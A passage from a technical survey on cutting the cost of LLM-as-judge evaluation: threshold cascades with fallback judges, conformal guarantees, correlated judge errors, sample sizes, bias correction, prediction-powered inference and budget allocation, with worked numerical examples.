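A cascade sends items to the fallback judge when confidence falls below a threshold. Its performance depends heavily on that threshold, so most of the experiments test how to set it and how well it works on new items.

### Choosing a threshold

The evaluator first runs both judges on labelled items from the intended workload and uses the stored verdicts to compare thresholds. The evaluator then fixes one threshold and measures the cascade on new items. Testing on the original items would make the cascade look better than it is, because the threshold that performs best on one sample does so partly by luck.

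In their study of Jev, Li and colleagues use the largest probability that Jev returns as its confidence. For comparisons, they call Jev in both orders and average the probabilities. They then look for the lowest (and therefore cheapest) threshold at which the cascade is at most two points less accurate than the fallback judge. A simple rule accepts a threshold if *d̄*, the cascade's mean gain over the fallback on the labelled items, is at least −0.02. A stricter rule requires

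*d̄* − 1.645 × *s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the gain across items (1, 0 or −1 for each) and *n* is the number of labelled items. The left side is a pessimistic estimate that allows for the small sample.

With 100 labels, the stricter rule rejects a threshold if the cascade gets even one item wrong that the fallback gets right, unless the cascade also gets at least two items right that the fallback gets wrong. But the rule makes losses of more than two points much rarer. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew labelled samples from their 1,850 comparisons, set a threshold on each sample and scored it on the rest. Under the simple rule, the cascade lost more than two points in 40–50% of draws, however many labels it used. Under the stricter rule, it did so in about 5% of draws with 96 labels, and in 0.6% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

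The formula understates uncertainty when the cascade and the fallback are equally right on all 100 items, because *s* is then zero and so is the estimated uncertainty. A cascade that does worse than the fallback on 3% of items would still show no losses in about 5% of samples of 100.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set thresholds that come with a formal guarantee. The user chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with human labels, and δ, the acceptable risk that the labelled sample was misleading. The method then finds a threshold λ for which

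P(verdict matches the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The search begins at the strictest threshold and moves down. At each step, it computes an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement from the binomial distribution, and stops when that limit exceeds α. Suppose α is 15%, δ is 10% and a threshold accepts 300 labelled items. If 33 of the verdicts disagree with the human labels, the upper limit is just under 14% and the threshold passes. If 40 disagree, the observed rate of 13.3% is below 15%, but the upper limit is about 16%, so the threshold fails. In a cascade, each judge gets its own threshold, based on the labelled items that the earlier judges left undecided, and the risk δ is split equally among the judges.

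Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 alone matched the human label about 78% of the time. With 500 labelled items and a target of 85% agreement, the cascade met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 met it in only 54% of splits when the threshold was the lowest one with an observed disagreement rate under 15%, without the upper limit.

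However, the guarantee covers only the verdicts that the cascade returns. At the 85% target, it returned no verdict for 37% of the comparisons, because even GPT-4 was not confident enough. These comparisons are probably more contested. In a sample with a 90% target, an average of 82% of human raters agreed with the majority on items without a verdict, compared with 90% on items with one. An evaluator who needs a verdict on every item would still have to pay people to judge the remaining items or accept less reliable verdicts on them.

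Computing the confidence score can also cancel out a cascade's savings. Jung and colleagues prompt each judge up to five times, each time with example preferences from a different person, and average the probabilities. This improves the score. On one dataset, it raised the AUROC of GPT-4's confidence from 0.64 to 0.72. But with five prompts per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much in OpenAI fees as calling GPT-4 once per item. With one prompt per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as the single GPT-4 call and returned verdicts on 60.9% of comparisons, compared with 63.2% with five prompts.

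The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting thresholds on answers from one group of models and judging answers from another. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of splits.

They also assume that disagreement tends to fall as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this assumption can fail. They ran the method with two cascades of newer open-weight judges, again with a target of 85%. On Chatbot Arena, the cascades met the target in 90% and 74% of splits. On a set of summaries, they met it in 74% and 59%. On HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harm, they met it in only 47% and 37%.

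Jin and colleagues then trained a small network to produce a better-ordered confidence score. This raised the success rates on HH-RLHF to 52% and 43%, still far below the promised 90%. The network also requires the judge's probabilities for every subset of the example preferences, which by their definition means 155 prompts per item.

Poorly ordered confidence may not fully explain these failures. A search that stops at the first failed threshold should keep the risk within δ even if confidence is poorly ordered, as long as the new items resemble the labelled ones. Poor ordering should mainly reduce the number of accepted verdicts. Whatever the cause, the results are a good reason to check a threshold on separate labelled items instead of relying on the theorem.

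### Matching GPT-6 Astra for a lower fee

Li and colleagues' cascade returns a verdict on every item, because GPT-6 Astra's verdict is final whenever Jev's confidence is too low. They set the threshold at 0.9 by applying the simple rule to 96 labelled comparisons, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench. They froze it before looking at the results for 1,610 other comparisons from the same benchmarks.

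They later ran the whole procedure live on two new workloads that they expected to be hard for Jev. One came from PPE, a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. The other was a part of JudgeBench with answers written by Claude. Using the stricter rule on 100 labelled comparisons for each workload, they set the threshold at 0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench.

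| Comparisons | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra alone | Share escalated | Share of Astra's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both, frozen threshold (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| PPE, live (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench with Claude's answers, live (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
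| Both live workloads (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

With the frozen threshold, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.7 points. The whole gain came from RewardBench, where Astra and Jev are equally good but make some different mistakes. On JudgeBench, the cascade was almost 11 points more accurate than Jev alone and 0.7 points less accurate than Astra, though the difference from Astra could be due to chance.

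On the live workloads, the cascade matched Astra exactly, with a margin of error of 0.7 points. It saved only a quarter of Astra's fee because Jev was much weaker there and strict thresholds sent most comparisons to Astra. With the old threshold of 0.9, the cascade would have cost 62% of Astra's fee and lost about half a point.

The share of the fee is higher than the share of comparisons escalated because the cascade tends to escalate long, difficult ones. In the frozen test, an escalated comparison cost about 1.3 times as much to judge with Astra as an average one. In the live test, the ratio was close to 1, so the two shares nearly match.

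In the live test, the cascade cost $12.50 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $16.60 for Astra alone. If an evaluator had to pay people $1 for each of the 200 labels used to set the thresholds, the cascade would have to judge about 49,000 comparisons before its savings covered the $200 cost of the labels.

A cheap judge isn't necessarily a good first stage. When Li and colleagues replaced Jev with GPT-4.1 mini, the cascade stayed within a point of Astra on both benchmarks, but at the threshold the rule set, it accepted only 48% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on RewardBench and 8% on JudgeBench. The cascade therefore cost 62% as much as Astra on RewardBench and 98% as much on JudgeBench. With Gemini 3 Flash, the cascade was much cheaper but lost 4.4 points on JudgeBench, because Gemini was too often confident when it was wrong.

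### When the fallback repeats the mistake

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports less encouraging results for accuracy. The researchers used stored verdicts to simulate cascades on nine datasets with human grades. Jev or the Decider came first, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the fallback. In their main test, they chose the threshold and the fallback on half of the submissions and scored the cascade on the other half, repeating this for 50 different splits.

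On seven of the nine datasets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best text-writing judge for less than half of that judge's cost. The cascade's cost ranged from 7% of the judge's on chemistry answers to almost 100% on English learners' essays, where Jev's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. When the text-writing judges read whole rubrics, which makes them cheaper, the cascade cost less than half as much on only four datasets.

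The best cascade beat the best single judge, Jev included, by an average of 1.5 points, but it did worse on six datasets. On single chat turns, it trailed by 7.3 points because it used Jev's label format, which is less accurate there than Jev's rating scale. Even with the most favourable settings and a threshold chosen on the same items used for scoring, no Jev cascade with these cheap fallbacks beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

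The gains were small because the fallback judges repeated Jev's mistakes. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and looked at the three text-writing judges' verdicts on them. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) gave the same wrong answer as Jev. Given how often each judge gives that answer on similar items, the expected share was 50% if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

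A cascade keeps these confident verdicts, but the fallback would rarely have corrected them. The cascade can therefore do better than its fallback on only a few items.

The more expensive fallback judges (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) repeated 95% of Jev's most confident errors. No cascade that used them beat the best single judge by more than 1.7 points at either price level.

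### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree more than their main results suggest. Jev gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 of Li and colleagues' items, and about 51 of those verdicts were wrong according to the labels. GPT-6 Astra was also wrong on at least 49 of these, so in this study too, the judges shared most of the errors that Jev made at its highest confidence. Some of the labels may be at fault, though. When a member of the team reviewed 26 fact checks that both judges had apparently got wrong, the evidence didn't support the label on 24.

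The conclusions differ partly because the baselines differ. Li and colleagues compare the cascade with its fallback, while *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares it with the best single judge. GPT-6 Astra was the most expensive judge in Li and colleagues' study but not the most accurate overall. The table shows results on all 4,850 public items, with a threshold of 0.9 for the cascades.

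| Arrangement | Accuracy | Fee per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 90.0% | $7.60 |
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra | 90.2% | $2.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 91.1% | about $3.80 |
| Jev, then GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.2% | $1.30 |

The cascade with Astra is 0.9 points less accurate than the best single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cascade with Sol is 0.1 points more accurate. The saving is still large in this comparison, but the gain in accuracy almost disappears.

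The Decider's results on the essays show the same effect more clearly. A cascade that began with the Decider was 17.4 points more accurate than its fallback, Gemini, but less accurate than the Decider alone when the Decider rated the essays on a scale.

The benefit of escalation also depends on the fallback's accuracy. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra was right on 60 of the 75 comparisons that Jev got wrong, so escalating to it could correct most of Jev's errors. The cheap fallbacks in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* agreed with the human grades about as often as Jev did on many datasets, so escalating to them often replaced an uncertain verdict with one of similar quality.

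But the results with more expensive models suggest that a stronger fallback may not be enough on rubric tasks. In a JudgeBench comparison, one answer is objectively better, and a reasoning model can find it by working through the problem. When people rate an essay or a chat reply on a scale, a model can't learn from further reasoning how they distinguished a 3 from a 4.

The labels are also less certain. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, so some of those verdicts may be defensible. For the essays, nearly half of the labels depend on how the researchers rounded the average human rating.

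The evidence doesn't show how much each difference contributes. Running GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback on the rubric datasets would help, since neither was among the fallbacks tested there.

### Adding a third stage

If one fallback judge helps, a middle judge might settle some items before they reach the most expensive one. Bouchard tested such deeper cascades with eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7. The models answered questions from five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics and coding. For each of 500 budgets, he chose the best models and thresholds on half the questions and tested them on the other half, using nine confidence scores.

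Allowing two models instead of one raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best single model that fits the same budget. That baseline is easier to beat than the best model at any price. An evaluator who can't quite afford the best model for every item has to use a weaker one for all of them, whereas a cascade can use the best model for some.

Allowing more than two models brought almost no further benefit. Bouchard compared cascades of up to three, four and five models with the best two-model cascade, for each benchmark and confidence score. Average accuracy did not improve in 118 of the 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Some deeper cascades did clearly worse, by up to 4.5 points.

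Deeper cascades have more models and thresholds to choose, so they can overfit the first half of the questions. This explains only part of the result. When Bouchard chose and scored the cascades on the same questions, which rules out a penalty for overfitting, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget. His simulations suggest another cause, which is that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others.

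None of these models was judging another model's work, so the exact figures may not apply to AI judges. The main obstacle probably does apply, since judges also tend to fail on the same items. Jung and colleagues used three judges but did not compare them with the best pair, so their results don't show whether the middle judge was worth including. Until there is direct evidence, two judges are the sensible starting point, and a third is worth adding only if it improves on the best pair when tested on labelled items not used to set the thresholds.

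### Confident errors and drifting thresholds

A cascade can't catch an error that its first judge makes confidently, and elaborate wrong answers produce more of these errors. Li and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, which presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 7.9% of comparisons in which the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

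At a threshold of 0.9, a cascade on the harder comparisons would be 1.0 point less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would remove this loss, but the cascade would escalate 76% of the comparisons. On general responses with no source to check against, no threshold would help, because the AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.498.

A threshold deals better with position bias, at least for Jev. Reversing the order of the answers changed Jev's verdict on 95 of 1,850 comparisons, and its original confidence was below 0.9 in 92 of those. A cascade would have escalated these 92 without a second call to Jev. Gemini 3.1 Pro was confident in about half of the verdicts it reversed, so an evaluator who used it as the first judge would still need to swap the order.

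A threshold that works on one kind of item can fail on another. A cascade stayed within half a point of Astra with no escalation on RewardBench, but it needed a threshold of 0.8 on the fact checks and 0.99 on JudgeBench. An average across a mixed workload can hide these differences. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback, the simple rule gave a threshold of 0.7 on the 96 labelled comparisons. On new items, the cascade scored 0.8 points higher than Sol on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench.

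By these figures, a workload would lose about 1.1 points overall if a third of its comparisons resembled JudgeBench, as in the labelled sample. This is within the two-point tolerance, although the difficult comparisons lose far more. If more than half of the comparisons were later difficult, the overall loss would exceed two points, even with the same judges.

Changes to the judge or its instructions can also make a threshold outdated. Jev changed 7 of its 350 JudgeBench verdicts between two rounds of testing, and rewording the instructions changed 4 of 48 verdicts in a separate check.

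Confidence can also be a less reliable guide when the judge has more options. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. They checked how often raising the confidence threshold lowered agreement with people, which should rarely happen if confidence is a good guide. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, agreement fell in 14% of the comparisons between thresholds with 5 answers and in 34% with 20, where 50% would mean that confidence was useless. Their remedy is for the judge to make a shortlist first, then choose from it only if confident. With 20 answers, this reduced the figure to 4% or less at each step.

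An evaluator can watch for some of this drift without new labels, because a harder workload usually increases the share of escalated items. To look for confident errors, which aren't escalated, the evaluator can also send a random sample of accepted items to the fallback judge and see whether disagreements become more common. In a run of 100,000 items with 31.5% escalated, checking 2% of the accepted ones would take about 1,370 more calls to GPT-6 Astra, or $17 at its average fee. Finding errors that both judges share would still require reference labels.

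## Sampling fewer items and correcting cheap scores

An evaluator who needs only an average can often save more by judging fewer items than by finding a cheaper judge. If a judge passes a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At a pass rate of 90%, a sample of 1,000 items has a margin of error of ±1.9 points, and a sample of 10,000 has ±0.6. The size of the full set hardly affects this margin, so a sample of 1,000 is about as precise for a set of 100,000 as for a set of a million. With GPT-6 Astra, judging 1,000 items costs $12, while judging all 100,000 costs $1,218.

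Comparing two systems takes more data than measuring one. If each passes about 90% of its own sample of 1,000 items, the margin of error on the difference is ±2.6 points. Giving both systems the same items narrows the margin, because they tend to fail on some of the same ones. If one system passes and the other fails on 8% of the items, the margin falls to about ±1.8 points.

### Looking for rare failures

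A sample large enough to estimate an average may be far too small to find rare failures. If one item in 1,000 is a failure, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. It takes about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

These figures assume that the judge recognises every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored transaction agents in production and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. A judge with that detection rate and no false alarms would flag nothing in about 82% of 1,000-item samples, and it would need about 15,000 items for a 95% chance of flagging at least one failure. On the paper's main batch, the judge reported no failures at all. A system that never fails or a judge that misses every failure could produce the same result, and telling the two apart requires human labels.

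False alarms cause the opposite problem. In a sample of 1,000 items that might contain one or two real failures at most, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of good items will raise about 50 false alarms. When failures are rare, it often makes more sense to screen every item with a cheap judge and send the flagged ones to a stronger judge. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are failures, and a judge with Jev's price catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good items. Screening all the items would cost $4.40 and flag about 5,100, including 90 of the real failures. Sending the flagged items to GPT-6 Astra would cost another $62.

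### More items do not remove bias

Suppose a system fails on 2% of items, and a judge again catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good items. On average, it will report a failure rate of

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.7%.

With 10,000 items, the margin of error around this figure is only ±0.5 points, so the evaluator would be confident in a number more than three times the true value.

If the evaluator knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the true one:

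true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Here the corrected figure is (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it for AI judges. The result depends heavily on the estimated error rates. If the false-alarm rate were 6% but the evaluator assumed 5%, the corrected figure would be 3.2% instead of 2%.

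With this method, the labelled items don't need to contain the same share of failures as the workload, so an evaluator might measure the error rates once and reuse them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did something similar, using 164 labelled pairs to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. None of the labelled pairs had two comments written by people. The paper assumes that the error rates carry over to such pairs, which it describes as plausible but untested.

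Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this assumption can fail. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. It passed right answers 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 9 points more often for Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In these tests, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident but wrong estimate that the less accurate model was better.

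In Fiedler's simulations, sharing error rates was worse than not correcting at all when the gap was 30 points for one model and 60 for the other. He recommends measuring the gap separately for each model before trusting a comparison, which uses up much of the saving in labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that can also let the error rates differ between kinds of output.

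### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the average without estimating the two error rates. First, the cheap judge scores every item. Next, a trusted rater, such as a person, scores a random sample of the same items. Finally, the evaluator adds the average difference between the trusted and cheap scores in the sample to the cheap average:

estimate = cheap average over all items + average of (trusted − cheap) over the sample.

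Suppose a judge passes 78% of 100,000 answers, and people label a random 400 of them.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 276 | 44 | 320 |
| Judge fails | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 292 | 108 | 400 |

In the sample, people passed 73% of items and the judge passed 80%, a difference of −7 points. The judge passed 78% of the full set, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 7 = 71%. The human labels alone would have given 73%, but the judge's higher pass rate in the sample suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the full set.

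The margin of error depends mainly on how much the differences vary from item to item. In this example it is ±3.7 points, compared with ±4.4 for the labels alone, so using the judge with 400 labels gives about the same precision as 540 labels without it. If each label costs $1, this saves about $140 in labeling, and the judge's verdicts would cost $4.40 with Jev.

A refinement gives the judge's scores a weight λ:

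estimate = trusted average in the sample + λ × (cheap average over all items − cheap average in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When cheap scores are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the cheap ones. Here it is 0.66, which gives an estimate of 71.7% with a margin of ±3.5 points. With 400 labels, this estimate is as precise as one from about 620 labels without the judge.

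Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the basic method is more precise than correction by error rates for yes/no verdicts and large samples. They also prove that the weighted version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The table uses their variance formulas to show the differences in precision for the system that fails 2% of the time, assuming 1,000 random labels and an unlimited supply of cheap verdicts.

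| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±0.9 points |
| Correction by error rates | ±1.6 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 points |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | ±0.8 points |

Two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the judge. The judge's false alarms outnumber the failures it catches by 49 to 18, so its mistakes vary more than the failures do. The weighted version avoids this by reducing the judge's weight to 0.27, but then improves only slightly on using the labels alone.

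Prediction-powered inference also has stricter requirements for the labelled sample, which must be drawn at random from the workload. Fiedler notes that each system generally needs its own labelled sample. The correction removes bias only relative to the trusted rater. If GPT-6 Astra is the trusted rater, the method estimates the average score that GPT-6 Astra would give, including its biases.

The method can be adapted to other measures. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to search engines, where people label single documents but the score applies to a whole page of results.

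### Which items should get the expensive rater

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many items to send to the expensive rater, and which ones, on a fixed budget. In the simplest case, every item has the same chance *p* of going to the expensive rater. The best value is

*p* = √((*c*₁/*c*₂) × *M*/(*V* − *M*)),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the prices of a cheap and an expensive rating, *M* is the average squared difference between the two ratings and *V* is the variance of the expensive ones. If *M* is close to *V* or larger, the cheap rater is no help and the expensive one should rate everything.

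In the 400-label example, *M* is 0.15 and *V* is 0.197. The table shows the formula's results for three pairs of raters, assuming each pair disagreed this often. The saving is relative to using only the expensive rater to reach the same precision.

| Cheap rater | Expensive rater | Share sent to the expensive rater | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | People at $1 per label | 1.2% | 23% |
| Jev | GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 19% |
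| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 8% |

The evaluator can do better by varying each item's chance of being sent to the expensive rater. The best chance is proportional to the cheap rater's typical error on similar items (the square root of its expected squared error), up to a threshold above which every item is sent. If a judge's probabilities are accurate, an item with a pass probability of 0.5 should be about five times as likely to be sent as one with a probability of 0.99.

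To keep the average unbiased, the method divides each correction by the item's chance of selection. If a selected item had a 2% chance and its cheap score was wrong, the correction counts 50 times, to represent similar items that the expensive rater didn't score. Unlike a cascade, the method can therefore correct the average for confident errors. But when a judge is often confident and wrong, a few heavily weighted corrections can make the estimate unstable.

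Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. The expensive rater was the majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict them. With settings taken from comparisons between other models, the method reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget the expensive rater alone would need. But the expensive rater alone needs at most 100 items for that precision, so the absolute saving is small. The saving becomes valuable when the evaluator needs a much more precise estimate or each rating is very expensive.

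When the researchers had no data from similar comparisons, they sent the first 200 items to the expensive rater to estimate the settings. Those 200 ratings alone give a typical error of 3.5 points or less, so the method can save money only if the evaluator needs a smaller error. The gains were smaller in these tests, including one that used human labels for whether answers were correct and supported by a source.

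Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the method improves most on using the expensive rater alone when the cheap rater costs far less and its errors are small relative to the variation in the expensive ratings. Choosing items individually helps further only if the cheap rater is much less accurate on some items than on others and its confidence shows which ones. Individual choice was only slightly better than a fixed rate on the human-labelled answers and the ordinary Arena comparisons, but had a clearer advantage on an Arena subset that excluded items of middling difficulty. A fixed rate is therefore a sensible default, and it improved on the expensive rater alone in all of their experiments.

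### Dividing a budget among items and judges

Two papers from 2026 cover how to estimate a score for every item instead of one average. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, consider one judge whose scores vary between runs. To keep the largest error on any item small, the evaluator should run the judge on each item a number of times proportional to the variance of that item's scores. Because the evaluator doesn't know the variances in advance, the paper's method first runs the judge equally often on every item, then repeatedly runs it again on the item whose average score is least certain.

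The researchers tested this on 1,000 human-rated answers from HelpSteer2, with two small judges scoring four qualities such as helpfulness. They report that their method needs about half as many runs as dividing the runs equally, but their detailed results are more mixed. With 50,000 runs, the method's largest error was smaller than that of equal division with 100,000 runs in four of the eight tests, and 6% to 22% larger in the other four.

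Even the smaller budget is 50 runs per answer, and the initial phase takes about 20 of them. Few evaluators run a judge that often. The result also depends on a setting that controls the length of the initial phase. When this was set poorly, the method was no better after 50,000 runs than dividing the runs equally.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, add a choice of judges with different prices. They prove that the evaluator should spend each item's whole budget on the judge with the lowest product of price and variance for that item. A mixed panel can match this only if several judges tie for the lowest product. How to divide the budget between items depends on the goal. If the best judges for two items have the same price but one item has four times the variance, that item should get four times the other's budget to minimise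 the largest error. To minimise the total squared error, it should get twice the other's budget.

Suppose GPT-4.1 mini's scores for an item have a variance of 1, and GPT-6 Astra's have a variance of 0.1. One GPT-6 Astra call costs as much as 31 GPT-4.1 mini calls, and the average of those 31 scores would have a variance of about 0.03. GPT-4.1 mini is therefore the better choice under the rule.

This choice is right only if both judges are unbiased, as Lee and colleagues assume. Saha and colleagues make a similar assumption about their single judge. If GPT-4.1 mini scores the item half a point too high on average, its expected squared error after 31 runs is 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28, almost three times GPT-6 Astra's 0.1. The 0.25 comes from the bias, so more runs can't reduce it, and neither can more judges if they share the bias.

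Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that this matters in practice. When they applied their method to three judges on HelpSteer2, the error levelled off above zero as the budget grew. They suggest that the judges' average scores may differ from the consensus scores used as the reference. They also set all three prices equal in this test, so they tested the trade-off between price and variance only on synthetic data.

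Lee and colleagues note that the assumption may be approximately true after calibration. But calibration requires trusted labels, and a calibration that is right on average may still leave errors on individual items. The allocation rules therefore work best for reducing random variation in judges that an evaluator has already checked for bias.

### Why a weak judge can at best halve the labels

Correcting a judge's scores is most important when the systems under evaluation are better than the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) considers a judge whose own answers serve as the answer key. A better model then loses credit whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge got wrong. If each question has two possible answers and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, the judge's ranking is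 the exact reverse of the true one.

Trusted labels can correct this, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels a judge can save. With a random sample of labels and any number of cheap yes/no verdicts, no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted ones. In the 400-label example, ρ² is 0.36 and the factor is 1.55, which is the gain that the weighted method achieved.

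If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The factor is then at most 2, so the best correction can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. Suppose a model is right on 90% of items and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. At best, the judge rejects all the wrong answers, which are 10% of items, and another 10% that are right. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and 400 labels give an estimate as precise as 720 would without the judge. If the judge's mistakes are evenly split between missed errors and wrongful rejections, ρ² falls to 0.20, and 400 labels are equivalent to only about 500.

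High agreement with the labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. If a judge rejected a random tenth of this model's answers, it would agree with the labels 82% of the time and report the correct average of 90%. But its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were wrong, so the evaluation would need as many labels as it would without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With yes/no verdicts, it stayed below 2 except when the strongest judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the factor. It was then just above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the slightly weaker Llama 3 70B, but still below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

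The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, such as when the judge has a reference answer. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 4. The proof also assumes that the evaluator samples labels uniformly. Sampling separately from easy and hard groups might do somewhat better, but it rarely more than doubled the value of the labels in the researchers' tests on strong models.

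Contests between two equally good systems are another exception. Each system's "score" is its 50% win rate, and almost any useful judge is right more often than that. If the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the factor reaches 2 at about 85% agreement and 2.8 at 90%. This partly explains why the 60% saving that Angelopoulos and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena doesn't contradict the limit. Their method also chose which items to send to the expensive rater, and they had trained the cheap rater to predict the expensive one.

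The same limit applies to a panel or a meta-judge if its final verdicts are no more accurate than the model under evaluation. An extra layer can reduce the number of trusted labels needed only by making the final verdicts correlate more strongly with those labels.

### Finding a good judge design with little data

Evaluators can also sample fewer items when choosing a judge. Salinas and colleagues began a staged search with 4,480 judge designs and 400 comparisons. At each stage, they ranked the designs by both price and agreement with human votes, so that cheap designs could stay in the search alongside more accurate ones.

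The small first stage works because most bad designs are much worse than the good ones. With 400 comparisons, each design's agreement rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, while the rates ranged from roughly 25% to 55%. When the researchers split the 400 comparisons in half, the two halves gave similar rankings of the designs, with a correlation of 0.88. But a design that comes first among thousands is probably ahead partly by luck, so the finalists need more data and the winner needs a test on new items.

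On 3,000 new comparisons, the best large design agreed with people 49% of the time and cost $0.48 per 1,000 verdicts. An existing judge design using GPT-4o mini scored 50% and cost $1.20. These rates are low partly because ties counted as a third verdict, so guessing would score 33%. Always choosing the longer answer scored 42%.

The choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the format of the verdict, where scoring both answers from 0 to 10 worked best. Averaging over both answer orders also helped. Asking for an explanation or for the judge's own answer lowered agreement with people, but this may not hold for current judges, because all seven models date from 2024 and none was a reasoning model. Salinas and colleagues did not select designs for low bias, although the designs that agreed most with people changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places.

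Testing in stages cut the number of verdicts by a factor of about 3.4, which is only a small part of the thousandfold saving in the paper's title. For example, testing 60 designs on 100 items, the best 20 on 300 and the best 7 on 900 takes 18,300 verdicts, while testing all 60 on 900 items takes 54,000. At GPT-6 Astra's average fee, this lowers the cost from $658 to $223, but with GPT-4.1 mini it lowers the cost only from $21 to $7. Testing in stages also saves no human labels, because the finalists still need the full set. At $1 per label, those 900 labels would cost $900 either way.
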